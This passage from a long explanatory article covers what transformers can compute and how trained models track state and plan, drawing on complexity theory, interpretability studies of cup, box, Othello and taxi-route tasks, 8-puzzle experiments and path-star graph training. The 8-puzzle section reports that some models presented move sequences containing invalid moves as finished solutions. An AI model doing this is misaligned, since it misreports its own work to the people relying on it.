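However, the bound needed to separate TC⁰ from NC¹ looks close to one already proved. *TC0 wires*, an unsigned August 2026 page on a website of open problems, describes a 1997 proof that a threshold circuit of depth *d* needs about *n*^(1 + *c*^−*d*) wires to determine whether its input has an odd number of 1s, with *c* about 2.41. Proving a bound of the same form for an NC¹-complete problem, for every *c* above 1, would separate the two classes.

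I̶t would be reasonable to bet that they differ, though expert confidence has been wrong before.

Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices, was 2. OpenAI proved in November that it is 9/4. If TC⁰ turned out to equal NC¹, the argument about cups would fail, but transformers might still be unable to track the cups, because TC⁰ is only an upper limit on what transformers can do.

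### Limits that need no assumption

Other theorems do not depend on the conjecture because they concern a different problem, function composition. Suppose a text lists the manager of each of *n* employees and then the office of each manager. Finding the office of Ana's manager means looking up her manager in the first list and then that manager's office in the second.

Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou proved in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) that a single layer can't reliably find the office of Ana's manager once the tables of managers and offices are large enough. The office table doesn't show who Ana's manager is, and a single layer can't look up the manager first and then the office. Attention would therefore have to pass on essentially the whole office table, which takes about *n* log *n* bits for *n* entries. But a layer with *H* attention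 heads, vectors of *d* numbers and *p* bits per number can pass on only about *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits.

For a layer with 100 heads, vectors of 128 numbers and 16 bits per number, that comes to 206,400 bits, so the theorem applies only to tables with about 15,000 entries or more. It also covers only one layer, whereas large language models have dozens.

Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu extended the result to several layers in *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-layer Transformer* (2024). For any fixed *L*, they constructed a task of composing *L* functions that an *L*-layer transformer can solve only if its width grows as some power of the input length. One more layer makes the task exponentially easier. The proof depends on information flowing only from earlier tokens to later ones. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that similar bounds for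 transformers without this restriction would yield new lower bounds for circuits, which would be a breakthrough.

These theorems prove, without relying on an unproven conjecture, that depth can be a bottleneck for dependent lookups. They don't establish that tracking five cups is hard, because the composition problems they cover have few steps and enormous tables, while the cup problem has many steps and only five positions.

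### How written steps lift the limit

Both kinds of limit apply to a model that has to answer immediately. If it can write out intermediate steps first, the cup problem becomes easy. The model writes CBADE after the first swap, reads that back along with the second swap, writes CBEDA, and so on. Each new arrangement takes a small, fixed amount of work, and the text carries the state from one forward pass to the next.

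Guhao Feng and colleagues proved an early version of this in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023). If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size can't evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve systems of linear equations when it must give the answer directly. A transformer of constant size can solve both problems if it writes out the derivation.

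Merrill and Sabharwal then worked out how a transformer's expressive power grows with the number of tokens it writes, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024). Their results use regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. Tracking five cups takes a machine with 120 states.

| Tokens written for an input of length *n* | What a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve |
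|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Hardly more than with none |
| About *n* | Every regular language, including the five cups |
| Polynomially many | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The result in the second row holds because there are only polynomially many texts of about log *n* tokens, so a shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. The last two rows require a slight change to how standard transformers normalise their vectors.

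Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a constant-depth transformer with *T* written steps can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can solve, in effect by evaluating one gate per token. This holds for transformers whose vectors grow in length as log *n*, where *n* is the input length.

Written steps can substitute for layers, but many more of them are needed. The neighbours method handles a thousand swaps in ten rounds, while writing every arrangement takes a thousand sequential steps. The theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist, but not that a model will learn to write the right intermediate states.

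### Recurrent designs with the same limit

An obvious alternative is a network that keeps a running state as it reads, as older recurrent networks do. State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, seem to work this way. At each token *i*, a layer computes a new state from the previous one and the input:

*h*<sub>i</sub> = *A*<sub>i</sub>*h*<sub>i−1</sub> + *B*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>

Merrill and colleagues proved that the state-space models S4 and Mamba are also limited to TC⁰. In S4, the matrix *A* is the same for every token. In Mamba, it changes with the input, but it is diagonal, so it only rescales each number in the state separately. In both cases, a shallow threshold circuit can compute the final state without going through the states in between. The same property makes these models fast to train, because hardware can process all the tokens in parallel.

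Swapping two cups corresponds to a matrix that moves numbers from one place in the state to another. A diagonal matrix can't do this because it only rescales each number in place. Two rescalings also give the same result in either order, whereas the order of two swaps can matter. If each *A*<sub>i</sub> could be the matrix for swap *i*, a single layer would track the cups exactly.

Merrill and colleagues found in experiments that transformers, S4 and Mamba failed to learn permutation composition with a fixed number of layers, while a simple recurrent network learned it with one layer. A state-space model whose full matrix depended on the input also needed only one. Some newer recurrent designs can express more, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes one that can express every tracking problem with finitely many states.

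### How far the argument reaches

The TC⁰ limit applies as inputs grow without bound. For any fixed length, a large enough network can solve the cup problem without being very deep. If each round of combining neighbours took two layers, twenty layers would be enough for about a thousand swaps. So the theorem can't explain why a model with dozens of layers would lose track after ten or twenty swaps.

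In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023), Bingbin Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate *n* steps of any finite-state machine with about log *n* layers, and that a constant number of layers is enough when the groups involved are solvable. The models they trained learned shallow shortcuts of this kind, which worked at the lengths seen in training but broke down on longer inputs.

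A network built for one length may not work for all lengths. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that some weights in Liu and colleagues' logarithmic-depth construction have to grow with the maximum length. This may be why *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* still lists as unknown whether transformers with logarithmic precision can handle every solvable case.

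Logarithmic depth is enough for much more than tracking cups. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) proves that transformers that repeat their layers about log *n* times can evaluate any Boolean formula. With enough blank tokens as working space, they can also recognise every context-free language, a class that covers the kind of nested structure found in programming languages. But *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that running a block of constant depth *r* times gives no more power than circuits of depth proportional to *r*.

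The difficulty of tracking state through a plan depends heavily on how the actions are described. "Swap positions 1 and 3" moves whichever cups are in those positions, so its effect depends on the current state. A Blocksworld action names its blocks, and it adds and deletes the same facts in every state. To find out whether A is clear after the four-step plan for blocks A to D, you only need to find the last action that changed this fact. That action stacked C on A, so A is not clear. A shallow circuit can do this for every fact and check all the preconditions at once.

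The S₅ argument therefore doesn't explain why GPT-4 tried to pick up C with D still on top of it. Merrill and colleagues similarly caution that the usual chess notation may make the board easier to track because it includes the type of piece.

Merrill and colleagues list graph connectivity, or deciding whether a path links two points in a graph, among the problems that lie outside TC⁰ if the conjecture holds. Looking ahead often involves a form of this problem, deciding whether a sequence of actions leads from one state to another. The limit therefore applies more directly to choosing a plan in one pass than to checking an existing Blocksworld plan.

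What a transformer can track also depends on its numerical precision. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy*, a transformer with a fixed number of bits per number can track only processes that never return to a state they have left. If inputs can be any length, that would rule out even a lamp with separate "on" and "off" buttons, and any plan that involves picking up a block and putting it back. Log precision, where the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, allows much more. Real models don't match either case exactly, because their precision is fixed but their input length is limited.

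A transformer may also fail to learn a solution that it can express. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) cites evidence that existing classifications of what transformers can express don't match the tasks they learn to generalize to longer inputs. In *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), a transformer that repeated its layers once for every symbol had enough depth to track S₅ step by step. It got 68.2% of sequences exactly right at length 40, within its training range, but none at length 1,000.

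## How trained models track state and where they lose it

A network can be deep enough for a problem and still learn a poor way of solving it. Researchers have looked inside trained models to see how they track a changing situation, and have tested how long those methods keep working. A model can get a fact wrong by never working it out, by working it out but not using it in the answer, or by missing a side effect that the text doesn't mention, such as block C becoming clear when someone lifts D off it.

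### Two ways to follow the cups

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small language models on the cup problem with three or five objects. Each sequence had 100 permutations, and the model had to predict the arrangement after each one. It saw only the permutations and wrote no intermediate steps, so each prediction took a single forward pass. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters already trained on ordinary text.

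The researchers used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a fact, such as the current arrangement, from a model's activations. Since a probe can also find information that the model never uses, they also used activation patching. They changed the first permutation in a sequence, which changed the final answer. Then they copied activations from the original run into the altered one and checked whether the original answer came back.

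The models fell into two groups, and models that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes ended up in different ones. In one group, the activations matched what Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm, which closely resembles the method of combining neighbours. Each round doubles the number of permutations combined at each position, so seven rounds are enough to combine 100. Until the end, most positions hold a rule for turning one arrangement into another rather than an arrangement of the cups.

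The other group started with a shortcut based on parity, which is whether a permutation takes an odd or even number of swaps. Adding up the parities of a whole sequence rules out half of the 120 possible arrangements of five cups. For example, after the three swaps that turned ABCDE into CDEBA, only the 60 odd arrangements are possible. Early layers can add up all the parities at once, and these models had attention heads that focused on the odd permutations. Later layers combined neighbouring permutations to choose among the remaining 60.

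Both methods worked almost perfectly up to about the training length and then failed abruptly. The models that used parity usually failed at shorter lengths. On sequences slightly too long for them, they often gave the wrong arrangement, but still one with the right parity. Li and colleagues suspect that the second stage of this method relies partly on memorised patterns. Models that didn't use parity started getting the parity and the arrangement wrong at the same length.

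Size had little effect on which method a model learned. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text tended to learn the associative algorithm, while those trained from scratch tended to learn the parity shortcut. Models first trained to predict parity alone usually went on to use the shortcut. Learning an easy pattern early can therefore leave a model with a less reliable method.

Li and colleagues found no model that processed the permutations one at a time from layer to layer. They caution that their tests can rule out an algorithm but can't prove that a model runs exactly the one they describe. Training also supplied the correct arrangement at every position, which ordinary text rarely does. The researchers leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in English.

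### Objects in boxes

Models seem to track objects described in English differently. Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced the standard test in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023). A text lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes someone adding, removing and moving objects. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". Kim and Schuster found that models could follow several changes to a limited extent, and they and other colleagues later found that training on code helped considerably.

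In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in three open models from 2023 and 2024, mainly CodeLlama 13B. The models had to complete the sentence without examples or written reasoning.

If a model updated a record of every box's contents as it processed the text, a probe at the last word should be able to locate every object. In CodeLlama, such probes located fewer than 30% of the mentioned objects, against about 12% by chance. Probes that only had to detect whether an object was in the box in question were right almost 90% of the time, against 50% by chance. The box's earlier contents didn't show up in earlier layers either. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts from the whole text in parallel once the question names a box, rather than keeping a running record. A failed probe can't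 prove that information is absent, but the gap between the two results is large.

Nikhil Prakash and colleagues had already traced part of this process in 2024, for boxes whose contents never change. Some attention heads link each object to its box. When the question names a box, other heads find where its object appears in the text and pass on that position, and a final group copies the object from there. Tang and colleagues found that models handle putting a new object into a box in much the same way, but with partly different heads.

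Removals are harder to track, because the model has to avoid naming an object that the text mentions. CodeLlama attaches a kind of "removed" tag to the object, which makes it less likely to appear in the answer. When the researchers erased the tag at the object's name, the model named the object again. A probe could also read the removal at the box number, including which box the object had left, but erasing it there didn't affect whether the model named the object. The model didn't use the information about the box, so removing an object from one box suppressed it in all of them.

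The original test couldn't reveal this fault because no object was ever in two boxes. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 examples for each of three situations where the fault would matter. The percentages show how often the model wrongly treated the object as gone.

| What the text describes | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
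| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and someone removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| Someone removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The hat case is the weakest evidence, since a person might also assume that the writer had mixed up the boxes and that the hat was gone. The pill case doesn't have this ambiguity. Erasing the tag corrected roughly two thirds of the failures in the hat and pill cases, but only 24% of CodeLlama's failures in the peach case, where the model also has to use the order of the two actions. This matters a lot for planning, because plans often involve picking things up and putting them down again. The larger model almost always got it right.

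Looking facts up on demand could work for a short Blocksworld plan, because each action names the blocks it involves. But the plan doesn't include a question about whether C is clear before the words "pick up C", so a model that works out facts only when the text calls for them may never compute the one that rules the action out. This would explain GPT-4's attempt to pick up C from under D, though outside researchers can't inspect GPT-4's activations to check.

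### Board games and taxi routes

Models trained only on game moves seem to track state more fully. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and co-workers trained a small transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players flip each other's discs. The training data included no boards, but probes could read the contents of the squares from the model's activations. When the researchers edited those activations to change a disc, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, so the model was using its internal board to predict moves.

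Chess gave similar results. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2022) found that transformers trained only on move lists could track the pieces and predict legal moves with high accuracy, given enough games. With few games, showing the models the board during training helped significantly. The models also needed access to the entire game, and performance dropped substantially when the researchers replaced full attention with an approximation. This suggests the models rebuilt the position from the move list, since a model that carried the current board forward wouldn't need the early moves.

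The results for Othello and the boxes probably differ because the next token depends on more of the state in Othello. The legal moves depend on discs all over the board, so a model needs the state of the board to predict the next move. In a story about boxes, most of the contents don't affect the next word until someone asks about them.

A probe can read the board correctly without revealing how the model computed it. A 2024 analysis on the forum LessWrong, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argued that the Othello model relied on many rules, each covering a small part of the board. These rules could work well in ordinary games but fail in unusual ones.

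In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested for this kind of weakness by training transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York City. Almost every turn the models produced was legal, but a model can produce legal turns without a correct map. If two routes end at the same junction, the same onward routes are possible from there, so a model with a correct map should treat them alike. These models often didn't. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' routes, it didn't match the real city and included streets that couldn't exist.

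The flaw had little effect on normal trips, but the models often failed to reach the destination when forced to take a detour. A detour takes the model to a familiar place by an unfamiliar route. Something similar happens when a model has to continue a plan after making a mistake halfway through. A high rate of legal next steps is therefore weak evidence that a model is tracking the state correctly. However, these were small models trained only on directions, and they couldn't reason in writing.

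### Effects the text leaves out

A model can follow every change that a text describes and still end up with the wrong state, because actions often have effects that the text doesn't mention. PDDL avoids this problem by listing every effect, whereas a sentence such as "she lifted D off C" leaves the reader to infer that C is now clear. Researchers call these indirect effects "ramifications", and they are common in recipes.

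*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) describes 13 planning domains in English and includes rules that give actions indirect effects, called ramifications. In one domain, a robot's arm counts as empty if it isn't holding a laser, stone or gold, so dropping one of them also changes the arm's status. The models received a sequence of 1, 10 or 19 actions and answered questions about the result.

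These are GPT-4o's scores from June 2024 on true-or-false questions, with one worked example in the prompt. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Question | 1 action | 10 actions | 19 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about a given object | 79.6% | 77.3% | 74.3% |
| Whether an action is possible | 79.8% | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| What an action changes | 59.8% | 57.0% | 54.0% |
| All eight question types | 76.3% | 72.5% | 68.2% |

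GPT-4o usually judged correctly whether an action was possible after one step, but its accuracy was close to chance after ten. That looks like a failure to track state. Questions about what an action changes were hard even after one step, so the number of steps can't be the main reason they were hard. These questions cover both direct effects and side effects (ramifications), so the score doesn't measure how often the model missed side effects.

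Handa and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the benchmark's training set, which helped it more with facts about objects than with the effects of actions. On sequences of 19 actions, its score on facts about objects rose from 50.6% to 66.3%. Its score on the effects of actions rose from 40.1% to 51.4%, still about what guessing would give.

Models have become much better at this since then, at least when the effects of actions are written out for them. GPT-5's valid 1,729-step lift plan required a lot of accurate tracking. But that test used PDDL, which lists each action's effects, so it didn't measure whether the model could infer unlisted ones.

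### Finding the latest update or combining them all

*StateBench* (Wiggers, 2026), an announcement from the research institute Ai2, describes two tracking problems in long texts. In the first, a model only has to find the latest update. If Alice enters the basement and later the canteen, she is in the canteen. The second requires combining many updates. If Alice moves to wherever Carol is, the model has to know where Carol is, and Carol may have moved to wherever Bob was.

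The accompanying paper, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, divides such problems into four levels.

| Level | Example | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Values never change | Set *x* to 4 | Find the value |
| New values replace old ones | Set *x* to 4, later set *x* to 2 | Find the latest value |
| New values depend on old ones | Add 5 to *x* | Combine the changes to *x* |
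| Variables exchange values | Swap *x* and *y* | Follow values from one variable to another |

The researchers derived all four versions from the same underlying sequence, so the number of variables and the positions of the updates match. They also wrote each problem in six forms, including code, spreadsheet instructions and a story about people changing rooms.

They first trained models with 275 million parameters directly on these problems, using up to 256 updates, and tested them on up to 64,000 updates. Transformers learned to find fixed and latest values within the training range. Beyond that range, some got worse immediately and others stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length, depending on how they represented position. Transformers never fully learned the swaps, even at the lengths used in training. Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, handled everything except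 swaps at every length tested.

Two open seven-billion-parameter models trained on ordinary text, Olmo 3 and a partly recurrent version of it, gave the correct value of a variable about 90% of the time when new values replaced old ones. When variables swapped values, the models did no better than picking at random from the five options, even on the shortest sequences.

Wording also affected accuracy. Small models did almost perfectly on values that never change when the problem used one familiar format, but were close to chance when the same problem described spreadsheet cells. These values require no calculation, so the errors must come from failing to find the right fact in the text.

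The researchers also tested four commercial models from 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These models had to produce the final state instead of choosing it from a list. They did well when the answer depended only on the latest value. When they had to combine updates, their accuracy fell as the text grew and reached chance level between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The paper describes them as reasoning models. A model could keep each step easy by writing down the state after every update, but its output would be very long because texts of that length can contain thousands of updates.

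The problem of combining updates also arises outside the laboratory. Researchers sampled short Python programs from CRUXEval and counted the steps at which changing a value could alter the final output. Almost every step mattered in many programs, while hardly any did in many others. *LEAPS* (2026), another test of long texts, includes the history of real code repositories, where missing one change can make the whole computation wrong.

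Most facts in domains such as Blocksworld and Miconic are easier to track because the latest relevant action usually determines them. This may be one reason GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could write long plans in those domains, even though strong models lose track of swaps.

### Sliding tiles

The 8-puzzle is a planning problem in which finding the latest update isn't enough. Eight numbered tiles and one blank fill a three-by-three grid. Each move swaps the blank with a neighbouring tile, so tracking the board is a version of the cup problem with nine objects. No puzzle needs more than 31 moves.

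Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave four models 50 random puzzles. The models could use up to 64,000 tokens and 30 minutes per response but had no tools. The simplest prompt gave only the rules and asked for a list of moves without the boards in between.

GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% of the puzzles with that prompt. Its success rate rose to 22% with three worked examples that repeated the board after every move, and to 30% when the examples demonstrated a simple search method. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle across all three prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none. Gemini mostly failed by making invalid moves, such as sliding a tile that wasn't next to the blank. The models often presented sequences with invalid moves as finished solutions.

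When a model failed, it got up to three more attempts, starting from the last valid board. In the most helpful version, it also received an explanation of the error and the length of the shortest solution. GPT-5-Thinking then solved 68% of the puzzles with the search examples. These successes took 24 minutes and about 75,000 tokens on average, and the solutions were more than twice as long as necessary.

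Restarting from a correct board was enough for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini to reach 18%, with no explanation of their mistakes. This fits a problem with tracking, because restarting replaces the model's faulty picture of the board with the real one. But if the earlier moves made progress, restarting also gives the model a shorter puzzle, so part of the gain has nothing to do with tracking.

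Finally, Schepanowski and Ling tried to take state tracking out of the task. At each turn, they showed the model the current board, a list of valid moves and its previous move, and asked for one move. None of the models solved any puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every run, which ended the attempt. GPT-5-mini made about 47 valid moves per puzzle on average, but these brought the tiles only about six steps closer to their places.

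The set-up also took away the models' memory, so Schepanowski and Ling go too far in taking the results as evidence that the models plan badly even when they know the state. Each call included only the previous move, so a model couldn't know which boards it had already visited and had to work out a new plan every time. GPT-5-Thinking did better when it could write a whole solution at once.

Still, having the board and the legal moves wasn't enough to solve the 8-puzzle. Solving it often means moving a tile away from its proper place to let another one past. A model that picks whichever move looks best at the moment will tend to undo such a move on the next turn and keep repeating the same moves.

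## Why next-token training can fail to teach lookahead

Next-token training may be one reason models pick moves that look good only in the short term. To test this, Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a planning task with a single decision. Models trained on the task by next-token prediction did no better than guessing at that decision, although it is easy to make by working backwards from the goal. Other researchers have reproduced the result but disagree about its cause.

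### One choice among three branches

The task uses a path-star graph, in which several branches of equal length leave a start node. The model receives a list of links, the start node and a goal at the end of one branch, and has to write the path between them. This example has three branches of four nodes:

- 7 → 12 → 40 → 5 → 31
- 7 → 88 → 23 → 61 → 9
- 7 → 54 → 2 → 76 → 18

The start is 7 and the goal is 9, so the answer is the path 7, 88, 23, 61, 9. The model sees the twelve links in random order, and every graph has new random node numbers, so it can't memorise which node leads where.

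Only the move from 7 to 88 involves a choice, because every later node has just one way out. Working backward from the goal removes that choice too, since only 61 leads to 9, only 23 leads to 61, and only 88 leads to 23.

Teacher forcing gives the model the correct earlier nodes whenever it predicts the next one, which makes most of the path very easy.

| Node to predict | Path the model already has | How to find the node |
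|---|---|---|
| 88 | 7 | Trace the branch back from 9 |
| 23 | 7, 88 | Find the link that starts at 88 |
| 61 | 7, 88, 23 | Find the link that starts at 23 |
| 9 | 7, 88, 23, 61 | Find the link that starts at 61, or copy the goal |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut for the later nodes the "Clever Hans cheat".

### How the training signal disappears

Training changes the network more when its predictions are further off. If the model gives the correct token a probability of *p*, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's score is *p* − 1, which is almost zero once *p* is close to 1. The shortcut is simple, so the network learns it early. After that, predicting 23, 61 and 9 contributes almost nothing to training, although it could have helped the model learn how the nodes in the branch connect. The only useful signal left is that the first node should have been 88.

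That signal is hard to learn from. To get from 9 to 88, the network has to do three lookups in a row, and an error in any of them leads to the wrong node, so getting one or two right does little or nothing to reduce the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan calculate that if a network has |*C*| candidate operations for each of *l* steps, it may have to search about |*C*|<sup>*l*</sup> combinations, or a thousand for ten candidates and three steps. But they acknowledge that all the steps in this task are the same lookup, so a network biased toward repeating one operation would have only ten options to try. The calculation shows why learning could be hard, but doesn't prove that it must be.

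A model that has learned only the shortcut picks one of the three nodes next to the start and follows that branch to its end, so it is right one time in three. Bachmann and Nagarajan checked this by giving trained models a randomly chosen first node. Except on the graphs with the most branches, the models followed that node's branch almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

They also trained GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, to write only the first node of the path, and it still did no better than guessing. The first node is therefore too hard to learn from its own label alone. The later nodes stop helping the model learn it, but they don't seem to make it harder to learn.

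The average loss makes this failure hard to see. A model that divides its probability evenly between the three branches has a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10, on the first node and almost zero on the other three. Averaged over four tokens, that is about 0.27, the same as giving every correct token a probability of 76%. With the correct earlier nodes in its input, the model gets 83% of the tokens right on average, but it finds only 33% of the paths. The failure is even harder to see when the branches are longer. With two branches of 19 nodes, the average loss is below 0.04, yet half the paths are wrong.

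### Reversed paths and teacherless training

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs of each kind: a small transformer, GPT-2 Large and a Mamba model. The models wrote the path without writing out any reasoning first. On most kinds of graph, they learned the training examples perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. On graphs with three branches of four nodes, for example, they got the first node right about a third of the time. Mamba doesn't use attention, so attention can't be the only cause of the failure.

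The researchers then changed the training in two ways. In one version, the model wrote the path backwards, from the goal to the start. In the other, called teacherless training, dummy tokens replaced the correct path in the input, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. These are GPT-2 Large's scores for complete paths on new graphs.

| Graph | Chance | Standard training | Teacherless | Reversed |
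|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 branches of 4 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 branches of 19 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 branches of 4 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 branches of 4 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 branches of 4 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

Reversing the path lets the model find each node with a single lookup from the previous one. This shows that the model can learn the lookup, but not that it can do several in one forward pass, because it writes out each intermediate node.

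The teacherless results are better evidence of that. The model can't read any of the path, so it has to trace the whole branch internally to get the first node right. GPT-2 Large's architecture can therefore represent the solution, at least for branches of four nodes and, in another test, nine. The model learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as expected if it was working backwards.

Teacherless training is also much harder. The small transformer succeeded only on the simplest graph, and Mamba didn't succeed on any. In most failures, the models couldn't learn the training examples.

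### What a perfect predictor would know

A perfect next-token predictor would not have to guess the next node. The exact probability of 88 is the sum of the probabilities of all complete answers that continue with 88. Only one complete answer is correct, and it goes through 88, so 88 has probability 1, while 12 and 54 have probability 0. A predictor must take the rest of the path into account to give those probabilities.

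Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, made this argument formal. An energy-based model gives each complete sequence a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score, so it judges whole answers by design. They proved that any such model can be converted exactly into a next-token predictor. Suppose *r*(*s*, *y*) is the immediate score for adding token *y* to the text *s*. The next-token predictor then needs the score

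*q*(*s*, *y*) = *r*(*s*, *y*) + *V*(*s* followed by *y*)

where *V*(*s*) = log ∑ exp *q*(*s*, *y*), summed over every possible next token *y*. *V* combines the scores of all the ways the text could continue. If *y* ends the text, there is no future and *V* drops out.

In the star graph, suppose moving along a link scores 0, any other move is impossible, and finishing at the wrong node scores −10. Starting with 88 leads to a future worth 0, while starting with 12 or 54 leads to one worth −10. The probability of 88 is then 1/(1 + 2e<sup>−10</sup>), or more than 99.9%. All three first moves have the same immediate score, so the difference in their probabilities comes entirely from *V*.

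Blondel and colleagues also proved that next-token training with teacher forcing has the same lowest possible loss as training the whole-sequence model directly. They conclude that Bachmann and Nagarajan found a difficulty in reaching that minimum, not a flaw in the objective.

The proof treats the predictor as a table with a separate entry for every possible text. A real network has to compute those entries, and a fixed number of layers may not be enough to do so in one pass. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that their result leaves out optimisation and approximation errors, and that *q* has to summarise every possible future using only the text so far.

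Bachmann and Nagarajan's models reached almost the lowest possible loss on their training graphs by memorising the first nodes, but they didn't find a solution that worked on new graphs. Reaching the minimum guarantees lookahead only when the loss is measured over the whole distribution of graphs, because many other solutions can fit a finite training set just as well.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's main claim therefore still holds. Training can fail to find a predictor that looks ahead, even when the network could represent one that would score better on the training objective.

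### Predicting several tokens at once

If the problem lies in what training finds, changing the training should help. Multi-token prediction keeps the correct earlier tokens in the input but asks for more than one token at each position. In the version that Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues introduced in 2024, a shared network has *k* outputs, called heads, and head *m* predicts the token *m* places ahead. At position *t*, the quantity to minimise is

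loss = −(1/*k*) ∑ log *P*<sub>m</sub>(*x*<sub>t+m</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>t</sub>), summed over *m* = 1, …, *k*

With *k* = 1, this is ordinary next-token prediction. With *k* = 2, the second head has to solve easier versions of the hard problem, which is finding 88, three lookups back from the goal. Given the path 7, 88, it has to predict 61, which takes one lookup. Given only 7, it has to predict 23, which takes two.

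*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on graphs with two branches. Models with 16 million parameters stayed at 50% accuracy with next-token prediction, regardless of the number of training graphs. With one extra head and half a million graphs, they reached 100%. The researchers used only the first head at test time, so the improvement came from training, not from a different way of generating text.

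They also worked out mathematically how this can happen in a two-layer transformer. For a three-node path, 7 → 88 → 9, the prompt ends with the goal and then the start, "9, 7". From the last position, the second head has to predict 9, which is always one place back, so the first layer learns to look one place back. The prompt lists each link as two neighbouring tokens, so the same rule applied to the 9 in "88, 9" fetches 88. The second layer then only has to find that 9 in the list and copy the 88 fetched there.

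With next-token prediction alone, the first layer gets its training signal only through the second layer, which initially attends evenly to the whole prompt. The target, 88, appears somewhere in the list of links but never one place back from the end of the prompt, so training pushes the first layer away from the rule it needs.

The proof applies to a very simplified network. Huang and colleagues fixed in advance which layer each head reads, and they analysed the layers one after the other. But they saw the same attention pattern in an ordinary eight-layer transformer trained on graphs with five branches.

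The extra heads help even when there is no shortcut to block. Huang and colleagues also used binary trees, where the path branches at every step, so the previous node never determines the next one. Next-token prediction learned these trees given enough data or parameters, but multi-token prediction did better in most settings.

The benefit depended heavily on the task. With seven heads, accuracy rose from 10% to 87% on 3-SAT, which requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions. On Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%.

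Several large models, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3, also use multi-token prediction in training. Their use of it isn't evidence that it improves planning, because it also speeds up text generation. Apple's *Your LLM Knows the Future* adds it to models after their main training and describes the benefit as speed. The models generated code and mathematics nearly five times faster with no loss of quality.

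### Putting part of the future first

Another approach changes the training text instead of the network. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) copies a piece of the later path and inserts it before the difficult choice, between special markers. The example path might become 7, [23, 61], 88, 23, 61, 9. The model has to predict 23 without having seen 88, but once it has 23, finding 88 takes one lookup. If the inserted piece starts with 61 instead, the first prediction also takes one lookup.

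About half the training examples had such an insertion, and the rest were normal. The researchers then tested the models on writing the path without inserting anything. The models were two sizes of Llama 3.2, a pretrained model family from 2024.

| Graph | 1B, standard | 1B, future inserted | 3B, standard | 3B, future inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 branches of 4 nodes | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
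| 5 branches of 4 nodes | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 branches of 4 nodes | 5% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| 2 branches of 9 nodes | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The modified text improved the models even when they wrote no subgoal first. On the graph with nine-node branches, the 1B model reached 91% when it wrote its own subgoal before the path. The subgoal is a written intermediate step, so this planning is not fully implicit.

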